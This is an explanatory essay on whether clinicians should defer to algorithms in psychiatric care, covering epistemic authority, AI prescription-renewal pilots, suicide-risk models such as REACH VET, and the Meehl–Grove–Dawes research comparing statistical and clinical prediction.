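# Clinician or Algorithm: Whose Judgement Should Be Trusted in Mental Health Care?

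## What does it mean to give a machine authority over a clinical decision?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a score, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a patient. Mental health services use it to estimate suicide risk and sort new referrals, and companies are now building versions that suggest treatments. Some of these programs are equations fitted to past health records; others are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their spread has revived an old disagreement about how far a clinician should trust a calculation, especially when it contradicts the clinician's view or the patient's.

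*Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (McCradden, Hui and Buchman, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department and asks for treatment for distressing suicidal thoughts, low mood and anxiety. Staff use a model that predicts acute risk to see the most urgent patients first. The patient's record contains an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable moods and often self-harm. Because of that diagnosis, the model rates the patient's need for urgent care as low, and the staff refer the patient back to outpatient services.

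The model in this case cannot admit or discharge anyone. The staff hold decision authority, the recognised right to make a decision and have others act on it. The model has acquired epistemic authority, which is the weight people give a source's statement as a reason for belief, whoever formally decides. The staff had two accounts of how much danger the patient was in, and they gave the prediction more weight than the patient's own report. (Whether they should have done so is an ethical question, separate from the description.)

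Philosophers make much the same distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority's judgement, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directive is a reason to do something. A hospital doctor normally has both kinds of authority, since the patient believes the diagnosis and the ward carries out the order, but software can have one without the other.

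Epistemic authority also comes in degrees. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) discusses a demanding version from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which anyone who recognises an authority adopts its belief and dismisses their own contrary ones. A clinician who treated the emergency department's model that way would stop weighing the patient's account once the score arrived. In a weaker version, the clinician would weigh the score as evidence alongside the interview and the history. Kerasidou and Kerasidou follow another philosopher, Dylan Popowicz, who bases a doctor's authority on mastery of a sound method of inquiry. In Popowicz's view, the doctor's job is mainly to help the patient see what counts as a good reason, and only in small part to hand over conclusions.

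*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) describes how epistemic authority can move from clinicians to software without any change in the law. A hospital introduces a system and presents it as validated. Clinicians then feel exposed if they depart from its output without recording why, and equally exposed if they follow it and harm results. A clinician who is short of time and unsure of the answer may defer to the score. The clinician remains legally liable while the software does more and more of the reasoning. Madeira and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. They rely on research into automation in other fields and on a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively for fear of legal action.

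Medical AI is meant to shift some authority from clinicians to software. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) observes that software can reduce human error only if clinicians sometimes give its output more weight than their own intuitions.

Utah has begun to give software authority over some psychiatric prescribing decisions. Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, plans to start a pilot there by the end of 2026 in which software renews existing prescriptions, as Constantin reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce allows the software to renew maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. It may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Requests that show signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy go to a human clinician. A physician must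 review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the software must exceed 98%. From request 251, the software's approval takes effect without a physician's prior review. Physicians check the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and the required agreement rate rises to 99%.

Legion is the second company to get such permission. Doctronic's software began renewing general prescriptions in January 2026, and state officials turned down the medical board's request in April to halt it. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

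### The tools in use and on trial

Most tools stop well short of having authority over a clinical decision. At the US Veterans Health Administration, the health service for military veterans, a program called REACH VET computes suicide risk from health records. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* names the Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente, two large American health systems, as others that have turned to machine learning for this purpose. REACH VET uses logistic regression, an equation that adds up weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, describe about 60 predictors drawn from two years of records, covering past suicidal behaviour, diagnoses, prescriptions and use of services. Every month the equation estimates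 each patient's risk for the next 30 days. The program flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest risk, about 6,800 people a month in 2021. Staff offer these patients additional care and decide what happens next.

REACH VET is a clear example of mechanical prediction, which combines data by a fixed rule so that the same inputs always give the same output. In clinical judgement, a clinician instead reaches a conclusion by weighing the evidence informally, in their head or in discussion.

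Limbic Access is a chatbot that suggests diagnoses. It runs on the websites of some NHS Talking Therapies services in England, which treat common problems such as anxiety and depression and let people refer themselves. The patient answers questions by typing or ticking boxes, and the software adds further questionnaires if the most likely diagnosis is still unclear. It then files a report with a risk level, the probable main and secondary problems and the questionnaire scores. A clinician reads the report and carries out the assessment, according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's lead authors work for the tool's maker. If a patient reports suicidal intent, the software directs them to emergency services at once and alerts the service, without waiting for the clinician.

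Treatment recommendation is less advanced. The psychiatrist Christoph Correll is chief medical officer of MedLink Global, which is developing a system called Comentra. In an interview, *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (2026), Correll described software that uses the health record, intake answers and what is said in the consultation to update a suggested diagnosis and plan during the visit. The clinician sees two or three options, such as adding a second drug for a patient with depression, and picks one or none. If information is missing, for example on liver disease or past mania, the software must request it before recommending anything. The article also cites a 2025 review that found 84 decision-support products for mental health care, only seven of them cleared by American, European or British regulators.

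Passive monitoring software works without an appointment. It infers mood, relapse or missed medication from phone use, wearable sensors or language, and alerts a clinician or a service. Madeira and colleagues warn that the signals are noisy and that services may lack the staff to respond. In another hypothetical case from McCradden and colleagues, a patient posts a joke online about jumping off a balcony after a day of bad news, and an app the patient had agreed to use notifies the psychiatrist. The patient denies feeling suicidal, but the psychiatrist applies for a compulsory evaluation.

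Language models also write clinical records. Clinicians across Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore have used AI transcription for more than a year, and psychiatrists there are developing PhippsBot, which would interview new patients by text and give the psychiatrist a report before the first meeting. Both tools can affect a decision without recommending anything, because the next clinician to open the file may read a summary before meeting the patient. Madeira and colleagues point out that a summary can drop qualifiers or turn a patient's story into a confident diagnosis. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026), Roy Adams, a researcher who studies these tools at the hospital, says no evidence supports the assumption that transcription improves care or leaves it unchanged.

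### What sets psychiatric decisions apart

Psychiatrists can seldom settle a question with a test. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron compares the field with cardiology, where doctors use blood pressure readings to adjust a drug, and with oncology, where tumour volume shows whether chemotherapy is working. Anyone can check those measurements. In psychiatry, the clinician both observes and interprets the patient's words, tone of voice and body language. Decades of brain imaging research have not changed this much; McCradden and colleagues write that reliable biological markers of psychiatric disorders remain hard to identify.

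In mental health care, clinicians get most of their information from the patient, and sometimes from relatives. A model that works from records uses only what earlier clinicians chose to write down, which may not include what the patient said this morning. When the model's score conflicts with what the patient says, there is usually no scan that can settle the question, so the clinician has to decide which to believe.

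Psychiatric diagnostic categories are disputed. Some researchers hold that two people can receive the same diagnosis without sharing any symptoms. A model trained on recorded diagnoses learns to reproduce clinicians' labels, and matching a disputed label is a weaker test of accuracy than matching a biopsy result. Models that predict suicide mostly avoid this problem because a death does not depend on a diagnostic manual.

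Decisions in psychiatry can also affect a patient's liberty, because psychiatrists can detain people and, in some circumstances, treat them against their will. In most of medicine, a false alarm leads to a further test and some worry, but a false alarm about suicide can contribute to a patient being held on a locked ward. A missed warning can lead to a death. Any case for trusting a tool therefore depends in large part on how often it makes each kind of mistake, which researchers report in several different ways.

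### How to read the accuracy figures

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom will attempt suicide in the next year. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Will attempt | Will not attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the test flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the test clears, here 882 of 980, or 90%. If the clinic lowers the score at which it flags someone, it catches more of the 20, which raises sensitivity, but it also flags more of the 980 by mistake, which lowers specificity.

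Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. Here it is 12 of 110, about 11%, so for each person correctly flagged, the clinic will approach about eight who would not have made an attempt. It depends heavily on how common the outcome is. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where 200 of the 1,000 will make an attempt, the model would flag 120 of them and 80 others, for a positive predictive value of 60%.

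The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of the outcome. A flag is six times as common among people who will make an attempt (60%) as among people who will not (10%), so its likelihood ratio is 6. Before the test, the odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag raises them to 6 to 49, which is a probability of 11%, the same as calculated earlier.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 5% risk for each of 100 people and about five of them have the outcome, it is well calibrated at that level. If only one does, the predicted risk is five times too high.

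The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Blocking the Reflection*, a 2026 review, cites a model for choosing among ten antidepressants, not yet in clinical use, with an AUC of 0.65. Such a model would rank a patient who will respond above one who will not about 65 times in 100. A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration, because halving every risk a model produces would leave the ranking unchanged.

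A tool can look impressive on one measure and poor on another. For deaths by suicide among all the veterans' service's patients, *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports a positive predictive value of 0.05%, or one death for every 2,000 people flagged, and finds that 98.1% of the suicides occurred among patients the model had not flagged. But the flagged patients, the top 0.1%, accounted for the other 1.9% of suicides, which is 19 times their proportionate share. The first set of figures matters most to someone deciding whether to restrict a patient's freedom, while the flagged group's disproportionate share of deaths matters most when deciding where to send a limited number of outreach workers.

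### The dispute in outline

Supporters of deferring to the machine point to its experience and consistency. A model can draw on far more patients than any clinician will meet, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adds that some systems in narrow fields are free of fatigue and human cognitive biases and give more reproducible answers. If such a system is also more accurate, supporters argue, a clinician who overrides it relies on worse evidence, to the patient's detriment. Critics object that the users of many of these systems, and sometimes their makers, cannot see why the system gave a particular output, and so cannot tell whether it fits the individual patient. They also object that the data behind the recommendations are often unvalidated, and *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Mental Health*, a systematic review from August 2026, concludes that many systems still need rigorous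 prospective testing before routine use. A professional must also answer for the decision, a principle that *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* finds throughout recent regulatory analyses, and critics doubt that anyone can properly answer for a judgement they have handed to a machine.

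## Why might a formula be thought more rational than a clinician?

The argument for deferring to a formula has five steps.

1. A treatment decision rests on a prediction about what will happen to the patient.
2. A formula draws on more cases than any clinician will ever see, and it weighs the facts of each case in the same way.
3. The formula therefore predicts more accurately than the clinician.
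4. More accurate prediction makes care safer.
5. When the two disagree, the clinician should therefore defer to the formula.

Any of these steps can fail on its own. A formula built on thousands of cases may predict badly in a clinic whose patients differ from those cases. A formula that predicts well may still make nobody safer if the clinic has no effective treatment for the people it flags, or if the formula avoids minor errors but makes serious ones. A clinician who has learned something decisive about a particular patient may also have good reason to depart from a formula that is right on average.

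Some clinicians reject the argument for formulas from the start because they see their job as understanding patients or changing their lives, not forecasting what will happen to them. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) reply, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, that nobody chooses a treatment without expecting it to improve the odds of a good outcome, and that this expectation is a prediction. The reply is sound, but choosing a treatment requires comparing how the patient would fare with it and without it, and a score that gives only the chance of relapse does not provide that comparison.

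Most of the research concerns the third step, and it goes back almost a century.

### The record since 1928

The earliest comparison of formulas and clinicians known to Grove and Meehl is the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 Illinois parolees, published by the state parole board in 1928. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the crime, sentence, age and previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided, while the count produced a forecast for everyone.

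In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared how accurately college counsellors and an equation predicted students' first-year grades. The equation used two numbers, a student's aptitude score and high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

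Phyllis Wittman's 1941 study came closest to a psychiatric treatment decision. Wittman devised a 30-item scale to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock, now called electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital's psychiatrists gave their own prognosis at a conference before treatment began. The table shows how often the scale and the psychiatrists correctly predicted how patients eventually fared.

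| How the patients fared | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slight improvement | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Moderate improvement | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Great improvement | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Over all 343 patients, that works out at about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the true gap was wider, because hospital staff also judged the outcomes and the earlier prognosis may have influenced their ratings. The scale's items were still clinicians' ratings, and only the method of combining them was mechanical. Some of these ratings were highly speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character.

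Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and found that the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in essentially all of them. The book alarmed clinicians and prompted many more comparisons. William Grove, in *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), judged that the book's conclusion had stood up extremely well, though Grove had long collaborated with Meehl.

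By 1996 Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies in which a clinician and a formula made predictions about the same people, on subjects from psychiatric diagnosis to business failure. The formula never had information that the clinician lacked, and in most of the studies the clinician had more. They counted one method as better only if its advantage was about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed rough equality and 8 favoured the clinician. The eight had no obvious common feature that would identify a type of prediction at which clinicians excel. The clinicians' experience and length of training made little or no difference to the results.

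Grove and Meehl would also count ties in the formula's favour, because it is usually cheaper. On accuracy alone, clinicians matched or beat the formula in slightly more than half of the studies.

The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%. The formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%, depending on the method of analysis. The 1996 counts are at the ends of these ranges most favourable to the formula (47% and 6%). Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, which is awkward for psychiatry, where the interview is the main source of information.

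Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues restricted their review to mental health practitioners. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covers 67 studies from 56 years of research and reports that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than clinicians. The gain was 13% in the most rigorous group of studies. It was 17% for predictions of violence or crime, according to a summary by Palo Alto University.

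Much of this evidence is old, and some of it is poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews behind the claim that structured judgements of risk are better than unstructured ones. Two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for clinical judgement. A later meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), included only studies that compared the two directly. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgements about the risk of offending, the tools were still significantly more accurate.

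### Why formulas do well

Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians do not give each fact the weight it deserves and do not apply their own weights consistently from case to case. Meehl compared the task to adding up a supermarket bill, which nobody expects a clerk to do by looking over the trolley and guessing the total.

Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 how much inconsistency alone can reduce a clinician's accuracy. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists read the personality questionnaire results of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted an equation to each psychologist's judgements, ignoring the correct answers, so that the equation imitated that psychologist. The equations predicted the actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), says this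 was true of 26 of the 29, while Grove and Meehl say it was true of every one.

The algebra of this result appears in Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. The correlation between a person's judgements and the real outcomes is

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

Re measures how well a weighted sum of the facts (a linear equation) can predict the outcome. Rs measures how closely the person's judgements follow their own weighted sum of the facts, and is used as a measure of consistency. G measures how similar the two equations' predictions are. C is positive when the person picks up something valid that the equations leave out.

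An equation that imitates the person has perfect consistency and no C, so its accuracy is G × Re. Suppose G is 0.8, Re is 0.6, and the person's Rs is 0.8 and C is zero. The person's accuracy is then 0.38 and the equation's is 0.48. If the person's C is 0.3 instead, their accuracy rises to 0.53, which is higher than the equation's. The equation is more accurate than the person only when removing the person's inconsistency adds more accuracy than discarding their insight takes away.

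A model of a judge is usually more accurate than the judge. Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 35 studies and found that the models were more accurate overall, with no clear sign that the result depended on the field or the judge's expertise. Most of the gains were small, and in some cases the models did worse. When 40 general practitioners decided whether hypothetical patients needed an antidepressant, they matched a guideline expert's decisions slightly better than models of the doctors did.

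Dawes asked whether these imitations had captured any expertise in how the judges weighted the facts. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan put all the facts on a common scale, kept whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column shows the results for an ordinary equation fitted to one set of cases and tested on another.

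| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better than either. This is partly because different weightings of the same facts produce similar rankings. If two facts are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. Adding up weak signs also cancels some of their separate errors. By the formula Dawes gives, if four signs each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another, their total correlates with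 the outcome at 0.47.

Experts are still needed, because somebody has to know which facts matter and whether each one makes an outcome more or less likely. Dawes thinks that experts are good at this but bad at combining the facts. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

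Clinicians might overcome these handicaps by learning from their mistakes, but they seldom get reliable feedback on their judgements. A psychiatrist who admits a patient as a suicide risk does not find out whether that patient would have been safe at home. People also recall a striking success more easily than a run of ordinary errors. Dawes adds that some forecasts fulfil themselves, as when a waiter who expects a poor tip neglects the table and gets one. Better feedback may not be enough. Goldberg told judges at once whether each diagnosis was right, over 861 trials, and they were still much less accurate than an equation that gave four scores equal weight.

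Most of these explanations concern consistency, and very few concern the amount of data. Burgess had 3,000 cases but did not use them to weight the factors, which he simply counted. Sarbin's equation used two facts. Wittman chose the scale's weights by judgement, based on earlier studies. Dawes mentions a task in which bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right about 80% of the time.

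The older studies give little support to the claim that a formula outperforms a clinician because it draws on more cases. Large samples can still improve a formula. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights beat equal ones only when there are at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the equation. Equal weights did better at predicting student grades, with 90 people and ten facts, while fitted weights did clearly better at predicting psychiatric diagnoses, with 861 patients and 11 scores. Grove and Meehl likewise found that weighted equations had the best results across their 136 studies. These findings don't settle whether the far larger datasets behind modern suicide models add much more.

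### Unique patients, and the wish to use both methods

Statistics about groups are relevant to decisions about individuals, although clinicians often object that each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl describe a patient considering an operation who asks how often it works and how many people die from it. A physician who answered that the percentages are irrelevant because the patient is unique would be evading the question. Similarly, anyone forced to play a single round of Russian roulette would care whether the revolver held one bullet or five. The objection is persuasive because it implies that a clinician who sets the percentages aside will know what is going to happen to this particular person, which is almost never true.

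Grove and Meehl concede that the objection contains one real difficulty. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and each group has its own rate. When they wrote, Meehl was 75, had a damaged heart valve, walked five miles a day and had given up smoking. Each fact changes the probability of death within the year, and each resulting figure is correct for the group it describes. A narrower group resembles the person more closely but contains fewer cases, and ten yes-or-no facts can divide patients into 1,024 groups. No rule determines exactly how narrow the group should be. A formula therefore gives a probability for a group that its makers chose, and a clinician can fairly ask whether they could have chosen a better one. This difficulty is also the best argument for large datasets, which leave enough people in the narrow groups to yield a stable figure.

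Grove and Meehl consider it an evasion to reply, as many do, that sensible clinicians use both methods and so nobody needs to choose. An equation might predict that an applicant called Jones will do well at dental school while the dean's committee predicts that Jones will do badly. The school cannot both admit and reject Jones, so it has to know which method is more often right.

Their reply refutes a vague compromise, but it doesn't rule out two ways of combining the methods. A clinician's impression can be an input to the equation, as it was in Wittman's scale, and Grove and Meehl accept this. Or the clinician can see the score and then decide, which is how most clinical decision support works. Comparing a formula with a clinician working alone does not show how well the two would do together.

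Others find it cold to use a formula. Grove and Meehl answer that a doctor who chooses penicillin because it did better in trials can still listen with sympathy. They think it is worse to choose a less accurate method because it feels warmer, since that means using the patient to serve the practitioner's feelings.

### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the best-known exception to the rule. Suppose an equation puts the probability that Professor X will go to the cinema on Friday at 84%. The researcher then learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would keep the 84% estimate. The injury is too rare for anyone to have included it in the equation, but here it decides the outcome. Each such fact is rare, but there may be so many kinds that together they affect a fair number of patients.

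Clinicians too often think they have found an exception to the formula. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction for 100 patients and agree on 80. They are equally accurate on those 80, and exactly one of them is right about each of the other 20, so whichever is right about more of the 20 is more accurate overall. If the clinician is right about 12, for example, the clinician makes four more correct predictions than the formula. Clinicians are rarely more accurate in the published comparisons, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be mistakes.

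In the 64 studies where clinicians and formulas were about equally accurate, each must have been right in about half of the cases where they disagreed. A clinician who is right in half of the disagreements gains nothing by overriding the formula. People miss this because they remember the errors they caught and forget the correct predictions they overturned.

Clinicians often disagree with a formula without deliberately overriding it. Grove and Meehl think that perhaps most disagreements arise because the clinician has weighed the same facts differently or inconsistently. Overrides prompted by a real "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the formula leaves out, might be improving predictions while the larger number of errors from other disagreements hides the benefit. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. If research supported this idea, they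 would teach clinicians to follow the formula as a rule and to set a high threshold for departing from it.

The cinema example suggests where to set that threshold. Anyone can verify that a leg is in a cast, and everyone agrees about what a cast prevents. The fact that a psychiatric patient has just taken an overdose comes close to meeting both conditions, whatever their score from last month's records, but a clinician's feeling that the patient is holding something back meets neither.

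The hypothetical emergency patient described earlier, whom a triage model rated as low priority because of an old diagnosis, falls in between. The staff could be certain that the patient had reported suicidal thoughts, but such a report raises the risk and doesn't make the outcome certain. When a formula lacks a predictive fact, Grove and Meehl generally recommend adding it. This improves the formula for later patients but comes too late for someone already waiting to be seen.

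A clinician's confidence is not much help in judging whether a case is a real exception to a formula. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combines 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians made judgements about mental health or psychological questions and rated their confidence. Confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.15, a stronger link than researchers had assumed, but one that still means confident clinicians were only slightly more likely to be right.

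### Closer contests in general medicine

Formulas have had less success against doctors in physical medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, throat infections and broken ankles. It compared how many patients each method cleared, and how many of the cleared patients had the disease. In 36 of 46 comparisons the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion, although in nine of those the rule cleared more patients and so could have spared them further tests. The rule missed fewer cases in two comparisons and more in eight. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than the doctors did.

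Apparent gains in accuracy often came just from using a different cut-off. One study followed 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung. A checklist called the PERC rule had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, compared with 71% and 69% for the doctors. The checklist missed far fewer clots but sent far more patients without clots for tests. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and Sanders and colleagues argue that this is true of the choice between rules and doctors in general. In psychiatry too, better prediction does not necessarily make care safer, because correctly predicting more deaths may mean detaining more people needlessly.

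The most common flaw in the studies would probably have favoured the rules, so study quality does not explain why the doctors did so well. In many of the studies, the doctors filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, and this may have made them more accurate than usual. They may also have had better training in this kind of judgement, because a doctor who suspects a clot can often learn from a scan the same day whether the suspicion was right. Psychiatrists rarely get such quick or clear feedback. If feedback explains the doctors' accuracy, the older research on psychologists and parole boards is the better guide to mental health care.

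Sanders and colleagues also found five comparisons, with mixed results, between a rule used alone and doctors who knew the rule's result but could overrule it. Among 830 patients with suspected appendicitis, a score used alone identified 90% of the cases, while surgeons who had seen the score identified all of them with hardly any more unnecessary operations. Among 1,002 patients whose family doctors suspected a clot in the leg, letting the doctors overrule the rule raised sensitivity only from 95% to 98% and lowered specificity from 57% to 24%. No study in the review compared doctors who had a rule with doctors who had none.

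## Does a model predict suicide better than a clinician?

Researchers have tested formulas for predicting suicide on a very large scale, because health systems hold millions of records and a death is a clearer outcome than a diagnosis. Most newer models use machine learning, in which software searches the records for combinations of facts that tend to precede an outcome. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of such models, covering 35 million records and about 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm.

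| Outcome | Type of study | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide or self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

A cohort study follows a whole group of patients and counts how many later harm themselves. A case-control study starts with people who have harmed themselves and compares them with people who have not, often in equal numbers. This design tends to exaggerate a test's accuracy, so the 82% in the last row is the least trustworthy sensitivity in the table. In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who later harmed or killed themselves.

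The specificities cluster around 95% partly because, when a study gave results for several cut-offs, the reviewers took the one that flags the top 5% of scores. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the cut-off matters. In its model of veterans leaving psychiatric wards, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 22% of suicides over the next year, and the top 20% accounted for 55%.

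Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. They rated 26 as high risk and could not judge the risk for the other 24. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a more favourable review, reports an AUC of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts. But only five of its 42 studies tested a model on patients from a different place, time or study (external validation). Nine were cross-sectional surveys, which collect the predictors and the outcome at the same time and so cannot show that a model can predict a future attempt.

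These results are also relevant to whether a formula gains much from a very large number of cases. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the machine-learning models predict no better than the earlier short questionnaires and checklists. Kessler and colleagues started with more than 89,000 possible predictors, but ten of them accounted for 44% of the final model's performance and a hundred accounted for 81%.

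Even large datasets contain few suicides. The veterans' data covered 391,018 hospital admissions but only 771 suicides. Kessler and colleagues trained one model on suicides in the first week after discharge and another on suicides over the whole year. The full-year model was better even at predicting first-week suicides (an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67), possibly because it was trained on more deaths.

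### Why most alarms are false

Of 10,000 people who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 2%, or 200, will die by suicide within a year. A model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, slightly better than the pooled figures for suicide, would flag 100 of those 200. It would also flag 490 (5%) of the other 9,800. Only 100 of the 590 flags, or 17%, would be right, and the other 100 suicides would occur among people the model rated as low risk.

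The next table applies the same model to groups with different levels of risk. The yearly risks come from Spittal and colleagues. The first row uses a million people because 10,000 would include only one death.

| Group and outcome | Yearly risk | People | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 50 | 49,995 | 50 | 0.1% |
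| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 10,000 | 100 | 490 | 100 | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 10,000 | 800 | 420 | 800 | 66% |

In the general population, 999 of every 1,000 flags are wrong. At 16% risk, about two in three are right, but the outcome is self-harm, most of which is not fatal. The prediction also covers a full year, while a clinician deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk over the next few days or weeks, which is lower. In an example from Spittal and colleagues, 6.5% of people leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. Over those four weeks, even a model with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice that of the model in the table, would be right in only 30% of its flags.

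A low score offers little reassurance either. In the 2% group, 100 of the 9,410 people the model does not flag will die, a risk of 1.1%. In the 16% group, people who are not flagged still have a 9% chance of harming themselves again.

### Clinicians on the same task

Suicide is just as hard for a clinician to predict, because it is rare. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues, which estimated clinicians' sensitivity for later self-harm at 31% and their specificity at 85%. If clinicians predicted deaths equally well in the group of 10,000, they would flag 62 of the 200 people who will die, miss the other 138, and flag 1,470 people who will not die. Only 4% of their flags would be right. The same paper cites a study by Randall and colleagues in which clinicians predicted suicide attempts moderately well (an AUC of 0.73) but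 predicted deaths no better than chance (0.55, with a wide margin of error).

On these figures the models are clearly ahead, but the comparison isn't fair because the two sets of studies involved different patients. Clinicians usually rate people who are already in distress, and it is harder to rank the people in that group by risk than to pick out the group from everyone who visits a hospital. Models also do worse when they are limited to such patients. In *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran their model on live records. Its AUC was 0.84 across the whole health system but only 0.63 among psychiatric inpatients.

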